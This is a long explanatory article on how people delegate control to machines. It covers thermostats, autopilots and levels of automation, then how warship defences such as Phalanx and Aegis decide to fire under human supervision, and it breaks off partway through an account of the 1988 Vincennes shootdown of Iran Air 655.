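# Delegated control in warships, aircraft, spacecraft and cars: what people have handed to machines and how they oversee it

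## What does it mean to give a machine an objective or a response?

In delegated control, people decide in advance what a machine should do, and the machine does it without waiting for an instruction at each step. It is common where events happen too fast for people to react, or where a job needs steady attention for hours. Warships carry defences that can fire on incoming missiles by themselves, such as the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system. Airliners follow speeds and paths that a flight management computer calculates, and many cars brake on their own when an obstacle appears ahead. Weapons that select and attack targets without human input at that moment have existed for decades, and most of them do narrow, bounded jobs (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*).

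### The feedback loop

Most automatic control uses feedback. The usual first example is the household thermostat, which opens Pearson's textbook on the subject. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the measurement with the setting. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the furnace on. As the room warms, the measurement rises, and when it reaches the setting the thermostat switches the furnace off. If r is the setting and y is the measurement, the controller responds to the error e = r − y. Its response changes y, which changes the next e, and the cycle repeats.

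Engineers call this a closed loop. A feedback textbook hosted by Caltech defines it more generally as two or more systems connected so that they influence each other. A furnace on a timer, by contrast, is open-loop because it burns for the same twenty minutes whether the window is open or shut.

The loop's main appeal is that it handles the open window without a rule about windows. But it corrects only what it measures. A thermostat mounted beside a hot lamp will hold the air around the lamp at 20 degrees and leave the rest of the room cold. The temperature also overshoots if the measurement arrives late, because the furnace keeps heating a room that is already warm enough.

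### Four things people delegate

A thermostat setting is one kind of instruction among several. Four kinds recur in ships, aircraft and cars:

- A target value is a quantity for the machine to hold. An autopilot keeps an aircraft at a chosen altitude, correcting up or down as the air moves.
- A triggered response is an action that people approve in advance and the machine takes by itself when stated conditions are met. A car brakes when its sensors show a collision coming.
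- A limit is a boundary that the machine enforces even against its operator's input. Some airliners' flight computers stop the nose from rising to the angle at which the wing would stall, however hard the pilot pulls.
- A cost function is a formula that scores possible actions so that the machine can pick the best-scoring one. A ship's route planner can weigh fuel against hours at sea.

The cost function is the least familiar of these, and an invented example shows how it works. Suppose the planner scores each voyage as tonnes of fuel plus a weight w times the hours taken, and picks the lowest total. A slow passage burns 100 tonnes in 50 hours, and a fast one burns 112 tonnes in 46 hours. With w = 2 the totals are 200 and 204, so the planner picks the slow passage. With w = 4 they are 300 and 296, so it picks the fast one. The choice changes at w = 3, where the totals are equal. Whoever sets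 the weight decides how much fuel an hour is worth, and so determines the speed without ordering one.

These instructions fail in different ways. A cruise control will hold its target speed on an icy road, even though that speed no longer makes sense. A triggered response may do exactly what the designers intended but at the wrong time, because something harmless met the conditions. A limit can block the one manoeuvre that would have helped, or take effect because of a faulty sensor reading. A machine with a cost function gives no weight to anything the designers left out of the formula, so the planner above would send the ship through a storm if that route took no extra fuel or time.

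People have long delegated to other people, and the engineer Christopher Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, takes that as the model for commanding unmanned military vehicles. Miller lists five ways for a supervisor to instruct a subordinate, each with its own duty:

| The supervisor gives | The subordinate must |
|---|---|
| A goal, meaning a desired state of the world | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot |
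| A plan, meaning a series of actions | Follow it whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Actions or states to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it cannot |
| Stipulations, meaning actions or states to include | Include them, or report that it cannot |
| A policy or optimisation function | Seek the best value under it |

An operator can combine these methods. In a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft, the operator picks a type of mission, such as denying an enemy the use of an airfield, and then specifies a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Planning software fills in the rest. As few as five selections can yield a workable plan for several aircraft. If the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that no plan is feasible. A prohibition such as "do NOT fly through this valley" would narrow the plan further,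 but the prototype did not yet accept prohibitions.

Miller's list largely matches the four kinds above, but its valley prohibition binds the machine, whereas the limit that prevents a stall binds the pilot. It also requires a subordinate to "report if incapable", which is useful only when someone has time to read the report and change the order. Miller reserves policy for cases in which a supervisor has to give orders well ahead, for circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The supervisor then writes rules that assign good or bad values to situations, and the software adds up the values to compare possible outcomes, so the rules work as a cost function.

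The breadth of the instruction also matters. Wood and colleagues contrast weapons that work within tight parameters with what they call full mission autonomy, where a system is given a broad goal and develops its own plan of attack. They find that research on full mission autonomy centres on air combat and on uncrewed aircraft that fly as wingmen to a human pilot.

### The purpose and what stands in for it

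The designers and crew of a warship want its defensive system to protect the ship. The system itself contains conditions on speed, distance and heading, or a formula built from them, but not that purpose. The designers chose the conditions because objects that meet them are usually dangerous. When the conditions conflict with the purpose, the system follows the conditions. If a friendly aircraft's measurements match those of an attacker, the system treats it as an attacker unless another rule or a person intervenes.

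The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic warning about this gap in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began with machines that played checkers. The simplest kind scored each legal move by adding up weighted features, such as pieces won or lost and their mobility, and played the move with the highest total. A more advanced kind paused between games to work out which weights would have best fitted its wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

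Wiener then imagined such a machine in charge of launching a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so its builders would have to use a war game with rules for victory. If those rules differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win by the rules at the cost of national survival. In a more everyday example, a bottle factory is programmed to maximise output, and its owner has a warehouse of unsaleable bottles by the time he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

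Wiener's warning applies only when people use a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the information to interrupt it effectively before it is over. In that case, he wrote, they need to be certain that the purpose they build into it is the one they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation of it". The danger comes from combining speed with a poor objective, because an owner has a chance to notice a poor objective in a slow machine and may not need to watch a fast machine whose objective is good.

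A stop button does not remove this problem. Wiener argued that human action is a feedback loop, which needs information as much as strength. In ataxia, a patient's muscles may be sound, but the patient cannot stand because the nerves no longer signal where the limbs are. An operator who has a working switch but no timely picture of what the machine is doing is in much the same position.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer laid down. In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still called the fears "largely unjustified" and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings.

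The warning holds even if Samuel is entirely right about will. The bottle factory does exactly what its programmer specified, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Fixed rules that nobody has thought through are enough to cause this, even in a machine that has no intentions and cannot learn. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about how often people will catch a bad instruction before it does harm, which depends heavily on how much time they have.

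### Supervision and the time budget

An operator who delegates usually stays on to watch. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine controls the process. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, adds that the supervisor sees the process through a computer's account of it and intervenes based on that account.

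In the late 1970s, for example, an operator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) taught an experimental robot arm to remove a nut from a bolt by recording a few positions and commands. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If it met more than a set force, the nut was still on, so the arm let go and repeated the turn. Otherwise, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could halt everything with a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick. Taking over was awkward, though, because the stick and the arm were by then in different positions, which the system had to reconcile first.

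Supervision takes two forms, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a person "in the loop", the machine waits for approval. With a person "on the loop", which Hawley treats as the same thing as "supervisory control", it acts unless someone stops it. The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system can work either way. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it, so a distracted or puzzled operator may fail to prevent a launch. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for a further step, where people can neither guide the system nor intervene.

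Which form is workable depends on the time budget, which is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which an action can still work. This is shorter, often much shorter, than the time until disaster. Wiener's example was a driver who reacts too late to avoid a wall. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 30² ÷ (2 × 8), or about 56 metres, to stop. If the wall comes into view at 60 metres, the car will hit it in two seconds unless it brakes. But braking must start within about 4 metres, which the car covers in roughly an eighth of a second, too quickly for any driver to react. At 100 metres, the budget is nearly a second and a half, which gives an alert driver a chance.

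Noticing, understanding, deciding and moving, plus any delay in the machinery, all have to fit within the time available. When they can't, asking for approval has the same effect as not acting, and there is a strong case for a triggered response. A standard example of such a short window is an engine failure during takeoff, just before the aircraft reaches the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely stop on the runway.

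A person on the loop faces a second deadline, set by the machine's speed, because they have to stop the machine before its action becomes irreversible. A defence that fires as soon as its conditions are met may leave almost no time for a veto, even when the approaching object is still a minute away. Designers can add a pause to allow more time for a veto, but that leaves less time to deal with a real attack.

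### Levels of automation, and what one scale hides

The best-known attempt to put these arrangements in order came from work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels, which run roughly as follows:

1. The person does all the planning and hands over only the execution.
2. The computer helps by listing options.
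3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person notice in time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked.
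9. The computer does the whole job and itself determines whether to report.
10. The computer also determines whether to do the job at all.

The most disputed boundary in the subject, between "in the loop" and "on the loop", is the single step from level 5 to level 6 on this scale.

The scale mostly describes one activity, choosing an action. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A collision alarm, for instance, gathers and analyses information but leaves the decision and the braking to the driver.

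In both of Patriot's modes, the radar detects and classifies objects automatically. Switching modes changes only whether the operator must approve a launch or intervene to stop it. An operator in semi-automatic mode therefore has full authority over the decision but may still approve an engagement based on a mistaken classification. A single number for the whole system would reflect that authority but not the operator's reliance on the automatic classification.

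The scale also leaves out how much notice a person gets. Ten minutes and two seconds could both count as level 6, though only ten minutes gives a person a real choice. The scale is a poor fit, too, for machines that limit what a person can do. A pilot whose flight computer prevents stalls is flying by hand, near the bottom of the scale, until the computer refuses a command. The pilot then has less say than a supervisor at level 6. Finally, a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control, which need not be true. An autopilot that holds altitude reliably can free a pilot to attend to the weather and the route.

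Even the four-function model may not predict what operators do. In a reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels may fail to describe behaviour in complex real systems. They want researchers to focus less on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems that designers of working systems face.

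## How does a warship's automatic defence decide to fire?

A warship's automatic defence fires when triggered, and navies accept this because a missile flying low over the sea leaves very little time for any other response.

### From the horizon to the hull

Radar waves travel almost straight while the sea curves away beneath them, so a ship's radar cannot reach a low missile until the missile comes over the horizon. From a height h, the horizon lies about √(2Rh) away, where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for that by using a radius a third larger than the real one, or about 8,500 kilometres. With h in metres, the distance comes to 4.12√h kilometres. The antenna and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar first reaches the missile where the two meet:

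distance in km ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

A radar antenna 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile then takes 92 seconds to arrive at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, or 31 seconds at 900 metres per second. A taller mast helps only a little, because the detection distance grows with the square root of the antenna's height. Raising the antenna to 30 metres adds about 4 kilometres. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres.

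The crew cannot use all of those seconds, since their own missile also needs time to fly. Suppose it travels at 900 metres per second, the same speed as the attacker, and has to meet the attacker at least 2 kilometres from the ship. Both cover the same distance before they meet, so the ship must launch before the attacker is within 4 kilometres. If the crew wants three seconds to judge whether the first missile hit before launching a second, the first must leave while the attacker is at least 13.4 kilometres away.

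| Seconds available | Attacker at 300 m/s | Attacker at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 | 31 |
| To launch one missile in time | 83 | 26 |
| To launch the first of two missiles in time | 76 | 16 |
| Inside the reach of a gun with a 1.5 km range | 5 | 1.7 |

These are best cases, because they assume that the radar detects the missile the instant it clears the horizon.

Phillips, in *Battle Group Operations* (1981), listed the steps that must fit into the time available. The example was an easier case, a missile that the fleet detects 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres) away and that arrives at three times the speed of sound in about three minutes. In that time the fleet must form a radar track, identify it, judge the threat, decide whether to fire, choose which ship should do so and pass the order. The chosen ship must then aim its fire-control radar, calculate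 a course, launch, guide its missile to the target, check the result and perhaps launch again. A large attack could require several dozen of these sequences at once. Against a fast missile that skims the sea, the fleet has half a minute for the same steps.

### Phalanx, the last gun

Phalanx is a warship's last resort when its longer-range defences have failed. It is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun on a turning mount, with its own radars and computer. It needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working after damage elsewhere on the ship.

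The system's search radar sweeps the surroundings and measures each object's bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude. The computer discards anything that is moving away. It then checks whether each remaining object is heading for the ship or could still turn to hit it, and whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum. An object that passes these tests becomes a target. The mount swings towards it, and when the target is about 8 kilometres away, a second radar with a narrower and more precise view takes over the tracking.

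When a missile is around 2 kilometres away, the gun opens fire by itself or, in its other setting, recommends firing and waits for the operator. The rounds leave at 1,100 metres per second and take roughly 1.4 seconds to cover the gun's effective range of 1.5 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second comes about 400 metres closer in that time, so the gun must fire when the missile is 1.9 kilometres away to hit it at 1.5.

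The gun fires 75 rounds a second, which empties a full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds. The radar tracks both the rounds and the missile, and the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it, using a feedback loop like a thermostat's. Each correction is delayed because the new rounds take up to 1.4 seconds to arrive, while a missile at 900 metres per second is within effective range for only 1.7 seconds. When the radar's measurements no longer fit a live threat, the gun stops firing and the system resumes its search.

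None of these steps identifies the object. Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded radio exchange by which military aircraft show which side they are on. It also has no information about flight plans, nationality or intent. The crew must therefore protect friendly aircraft, and crews have sometimes failed to do so.

The operator can adjust the two speed limits within bounds. Setting the lower limit high enough to exclude birds and helicopters also excludes slow attack drones, and reducing it to include the drones lets in more harmless traffic. The current version, Block 1B, adds an infrared camera that lets the operator look at slow aircraft and small boats before firing.

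Phalanx can apply its firing rule in two seconds, but only if someone has anticipated a threat and taken it off standby beforehand. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose crew expected no attack and had left the gun on standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died.

### Goalkeeper and Trophy

The Dutch Goalkeeper does the same job with a heavier gun, a seven-barrelled 30-millimetre weapon that the US Air Force also mounts in its A-10 attack aircraft. Once the crew has activated it, it handles everything from the search to the choice of the next target. The figure usually quoted for a sea-skimming missile at twice the speed of sound is 5.5 seconds from detection to destruction, with the gun opening fire at 1,500 metres and finishing at 300. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in under two seconds. The heavier rounds do more damage but don't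 give an operator more time, and one who wanted to approve each burst would have to do it in the few seconds before the gun opened fire.

Armoured vehicles have even less time to react. Trophy, an Israeli system that Israel's army first used successfully in combat in 2011, protects tanks against rockets and guided missiles. Flat radar panels around the turret detect an incoming projectile, and a computer works out whether it will hit the vehicle. Only if it will hit does a launcher turn and fire a spray of metal fragments, which breaks up the warhead a short distance away. A rocket fired from 100 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, about the time a person needs to react to a light. The crew therefore decides only whether to have the system on, which depends mostly on whether friendly soldiers are walking close to the tank.

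### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis works on a larger scale. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as one system for the whole sequence "from detection to kill". Its radar searches for objects, tracks them and guides missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 objects. Each object becomes a track, and a computer called Command and Decision compares the tracks with doctrine statements, the rules that set which tracks get which automatic response.

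Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, explains that a doctrine statement is an if-then rule that operators enter at a console. It can refer to a track's position and altitude, its course and speed, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. It can also use the track's assigned identity and its reply to an IFF signal. Real statements are secret, but an invented one might run like this:

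> If a track is in the air, below 100 metres and within 25 kilometres; if it is closing at more than 250 metres per second and would pass within 1 kilometre of the ship; and if its identity is unknown or hostile and it has given no friendly IFF reply; then fire missiles at it automatically.

An airliner at 10,000 metres fails the altitude condition. A fishing company's helicopter fails the speed condition. A propeller-driven attack drone also fails it, so someone would have to deal with the drone by hand or through another statement. If a friendly fighter returns low and fast with a broken transponder, it meets every condition other than identity, and its safety depends on whether someone aboard the ship has already labelled its track as friendly.

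The condition about passing within 1 kilometre uses the closest point of approach, which is the track's range multiplied by the sine of the angle between its course and the line to the ship. At a range of 20 kilometres, a track heading 2 degrees off the ship would pass 0.7 kilometres away, and one heading 3 degrees off would pass 1.05 kilometres away. An error of one degree in the measured course can therefore change whether a track meets the condition.

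A doctrine statement also fixes how far the computer may go. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, describes four settings:

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the tracks | Work up the shot and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the firing solution | Decide and fire |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of it | Take a positive action before launch |
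| Auto-Special | Selects the track and fires | Nothing, unless the person wants to stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a person in the loop, since someone must still approve firing. Only Auto-Special fires without approval, with a person on the loop who can stop it. A captain can use different settings for different threats, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

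American aircraft carriers and amphibious ships mostly rely on a different network, the Ship Self-Defense System. It connects the radars, electronic receivers, short-range missiles and guns that a ship already has, and it too can run from detection to firing under doctrine that the crew selects. It is meant to defend its own ship, while Aegis also protects the ships around it. Both have an advantage over Phalanx because they use several sensors. Before firing, they can compare an object reported by one radar with what other sensors receive, including emissions from a missile's own seeker.

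### Who writes the rules, and who can stop them

Months before a deployment, the officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis meet as a doctrine review board. They study the mission, the region and the opponent's likely weapons, then propose doctrine statements for the captain to approve. Only the captain, or a watch officer the captain has authorised in written orders, may activate them. The statements differ from ship to ship, since a destroyer in the western Pacific would prepare for Chinese missiles and one in the Persian Gulf for Iranian ones. Operators of the Army's Patriot system in 2003, by contrast, could only choose among a few modes, with rules the designers had written years earlier.

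When the ship arrives, the crew tests the statements against the local traffic to see whether anything harmless would trigger them. This is safe because of the Fire Inhibit Switch, a key that cuts the electrical supply to the launchers. When the key is turned to red or removed, no software command can launch a missile.

Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the settings in a simulator at Dahlgren, Virginia, under Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre. In manual mode the crew took well under a minute to go from a new track to a launch. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special only "a handful of heartbeats" passed between turning the key to green and the launch. After each shot the officer turned the key back to red. Galluch then had the crew abort a missile in flight, and it destroyed itself a few seconds after they pressed the button.

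Going by the radar-horizon figures, a missile flying at 300 metres per second allows 83 seconds, which is comfortably enough for a manual launch. Against one at 900 metres per second, the limit is 26 seconds for a single shot and 16 for the first of two, so even Semi-Auto may be too slow. The number of missiles also matters. Galluch was content to handle one or two by hand and had spent months at a time in the Gulf with no doctrine active. But a watch has only ten or twelve people, who may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats when several missiles arrive from different directions. For that case, a captain prepares what the Navy calls saturation doctrine, a set of tested statements that one button activates.

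The key complicates the textbook distinction between "in the loop" and "on the loop". With Auto-Special active and the key at red, nothing launches until an officer turns it, so a person in effect approves the shot. Once the key is at green, the same software in the same mode fires unless someone intervenes. Whether a person must act before the system fires therefore depends on the key's position as well as the mode.

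Scharre thinks such a ship can be called safe only if people supervise it. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he rejects the claim that Aegis is already a precedent for robots that hunt on their own. He argues that a fair comparison would be a ship in full Auto-Special, pointed at the enemy with no crew aboard.

According to Montgomery, a US Navy commander, the Navy does not use Aegis without a deliberate break in which a person decides whether to fire. It builds this break into both the doctrine statements and the key. In interviews, operators said this is because they believe the decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer and because they do not trust the system enough to let it run by itself. Radar sometimes shows objects that do not exist and misses ones that do, especially near coasts, and operators are unsure how several doctrine statements will interact.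 Schmid, Zitzman and colleagues (2005) raised the same problem from the engineers' side in *Next Generation Combat Systems*, writing that working out what a system will do if left alone is "not a trivial exercise".

Montgomery thinks the break may lead to the loss of a ship. The paper opens with an invented attack on the destroyer USS Nitze near a Chinese-held reef in the South China Sea. The key is off, as is normal in peacetime, and missiles travelling at three times the speed of sound strike within five seconds of the general alarm. The arithmetic is sound, since such a missile would take about 22 seconds to arrive from 12 nautical miles away. Rich Calabrese, who directed naval mission systems at Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, took a similar view in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. He said Aegis could in theory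 have run fully autonomously from the start, and that the crew chooses how far it does so. But with current threats "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", so the operator is left with a veto, which the Navy calls command by negation.

Lockheed Martin has an interest in more automation, and neither Calabrese nor Montgomery gives figures for how often a fully automatic ship would fire by mistake. Their case is strong for fast missiles that appear at the horizon in wartime, but much weaker for a peacetime patrol among airliners and fishing boats, where a false alarm is far more likely than an attack. The Navy tries to serve both situations by preparing and testing the rules but leaving them off until a fight looks likely. This leaves ships vulnerable to a surprise attack like the one on USS Stark.

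### Origins and spread

Automatic weapons are older than the computers that now run them. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, starts the American history with Fido, a torpedo that Allied aircraft first used in May 1943. In the water, Fido used underwater microphones around its body to steer towards the noise of a German submarine. The aircraft's crew had already chosen that submarine as the target. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, distinguishes this from a weapon that selects a target by itself after people switch it on. The CAPTOR mine of 1979 selected its own targets in this way. It lay anchored in deep water with nobody watching it, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine.

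Large numbers of attackers pushed air defence towards automation. Japanese suicide pilots off Okinawa in 1945 gave the US Navy its first large battle against what were, in effect, guided missiles, and the United States then faced the prospect of Soviet bombers with atomic weapons. From the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars and computers across North America, turned radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences could reach each one. The operators then gave the orders. The Navy began work on a smaller version for its fleets, the Naval Tactical Data System, in 1956. These systems automated tracking, and weapons introduced in the following decades automated firing. The Navy fitted Phalanx to its first ship in 1980 and commissioned the first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, in 1983.

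Such modes are now common. Fifteen countries besides the United States have used Phalanx. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published in February 2015, Scharre and Michael Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can select and fire at targets under human supervision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) still names Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as its main examples of systems long in service. The count of 30 is more than a decade old and covers only ownership. Navies seldom publish how often crews turn the automatic modes on.

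### The Red Sea

The heaviest recent use of these defences began in October 2023, when the Houthi movement in Yemen started firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden. On 19 October, the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in ten hours. The U.S. Navy called it the most intense combat by a U.S. warship since the Second World War. Task & Purpose reported that Carney engaged Houthi weapons 51 times during its eight-month deployment.

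Carney's commander, Jeremy Robertson, gave reporters a rare account of the timing. The crew themselves had to establish whether a missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure no sailor was on deck near the launchers. The whole process took nine to 20 seconds, which was fast enough for many of the cases in the table above.

In the closest known call, on 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile at about 11:30 p.m. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported no damage or injuries and did not name the weapon the ship had used. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported that a defence official later confirmed that the missile had come that close and that Phalanx had destroyed it. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* noted that earlier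 intercepts had happened eight miles or more from the ships.

Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or 306 metres per second. At that speed a missile covers a nautical mile in six seconds. If it flew 5 metres above the sea, the radar could have detected it about 90 seconds before impact, which should have been enough time for the ship's longer-range weapons. Jan van Tol, a retired warship captain, suggested to Military Times that the missile may have flown so low that the ship detected it late. Gravely may also have fired its five-inch gun and missed. The official declined to explain.

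Nobody has said publicly whether Gravely's gun fired by itself or on an operator's approval, or which Aegis doctrine was active. The limited information about other ships suggests that people approve most shots. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) describes rooms of 10 to 20 sailors where the air-warfare watch flags an inbound missile and approves the order to fire. Crews could still use automatic modes at particular moments, and six seconds before impact would be a natural time to do so.

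Crews had more trouble identifying targets than dealing with their speed. An officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen can be recognised by its speed and origin, but drones "just act like airplanes". A former destroyer commander said that an unknown track heading for the aircraft carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots would probably be a returning American fighter. If a drone was flying lower at a similar bearing and range, the radar or the crew could swap the two tracks, so sailors had to keep selecting and checking them again. Sand in the air also produced false tracks that moved towards the ship at 780 knots and then vanished, and crews used to dropping these all day could drop the track of a real missile by mistake.

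These errors matter because a doctrine statement acts on whatever identity the track carries. Ships share their tracks over a radio network, and one ship can force an identity onto a track even if another disagrees. If that identity is wrong, a correct rule produces the wrong response. In December 2024, during an attack of this kind, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter.

### Drones, updates and machine learning

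Fighting the Houthis led the Navy to revise its automatic systems faster. Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reported that by January 2025, forces in the Red Sea had used a rapid feedback process 55 times in 15 months. Analysts ashore study a battle and send new tactics or software to the ships by radio link, which officials said takes about 48 hours. Formal testing is far slower. *Aegis Modernization Program*, the 2024 fiscal year review by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, found too few data to judge the effectiveness of the Aegis versions then in service or of the newest one, Baseline 10. In a March 2024 test, problems with the new radar and with Aegis kept testers from collecting much of the data they needed. They expect to finish assessing Baseline 10 in 2028. The older versions have since shot down many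 Houthi weapons, but this is weaker evidence of how they would perform against a large salvo of faster missiles than of their ability to hit targets at all.

Missiles are also an expensive way to shoot down cheap drones. In 2025 the Navy began to put small interceptor drones, Raytheon's Coyote and Anduril's Roadrunner, on some destroyers. Lasers are another option, and by 2021 Lockheed Martin had fired one under the control of Aegis software in its New Jersey laboratory. Drones are slower than missiles, so crews have more time to decide. A drone at 50 metres per second needs over nine minutes to cover 28 kilometres. That is enough time for a person to approve a shot at one drone, but when thirty arrive together there is again a case for automatic fire.

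Machine learning has a smaller publicly known role in these firing decisions than recent debates about "AI" suggest. People write the rules, called doctrine statements, that govern firing. Calabrese said that newer Aegis software gives operators probabilities and reasons for its recommendations, but did not say that any of it was learned from data. *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* divided the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage into 28 functions and proposed AI methods for them in future systems.

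Learned software is most likely to be used for recognising targets. Work expects it to reduce mistakes, and notes that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, mostly by people. A learned classifier would supply the identity on which a doctrine statement relies. The crew could still read the statement and test it with the key at red, but they could not read the classifier, or predict from a few trials how it would label an unfamiliar drone. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that such brittleness and opacity are design faults that operators cannot repair, and that the conditions for overseeing a system are largely set once it is fielded. This is too strong a claim about Aegis today, because its crews write new rules for every deployment and the Navy alters its software during campaigns. It would apply to a ship whose captain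 controlled the rules for firing but had no say in how the software told a drone from an airliner.

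## What went wrong when air defences shot at friends and civilians?

Most public knowledge of how automatic air defences fail comes from inquiries into a few shootdowns. The final decision was made by a person in some cases and a computer in others, but nearly all began with a friendly or civilian aircraft misidentified on somebody's screen.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments on them. Engineers at Dahlgren used the ship's data tapes to work out, second by second, what the radar had measured and what the computers had stored. Fogarty could then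 compare the data with what the crew remembered.

At 0643 GMT, Vincennes and the frigate USS Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared, on a course towards Vincennes. The flight was 27 minutes behind the timetable that the ship's crew had. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Since the attack on USS Stark, the Navy had told captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first.

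| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | New track at 87 km with a civilian transponder code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0650 | 63 km away at 6,160 feet, same civilian code | Announced a military code and an F-14 |
| 0651 | 54 km away at 7,000 feet | Told headquarters the ship would fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turned |
| 0652 | 37 km away at about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
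| 0653 | 26 km away at 12,000 feet | Reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up |
| 0654 | 19 km away at 12,950 feet, still climbing | The captain had turned the firing key, and two missiles left the ship |

The missile hit 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the first radar detection. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. For much of this time Rogers was dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, books and loose equipment flew off the desks.

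The mistaken F-14 identification came from the way the equipment worked. The identification supervisor had a separate indicator for querying transponders, which picked up replies only from a chosen distance. The supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. An operator had to adjust the indicator's range by hand, so it kept picking up replies from Bandar Abbas as the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea's surface. The indicator displayed a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computer, which matches replies to tracks, only ever held the airliner's civilian code.

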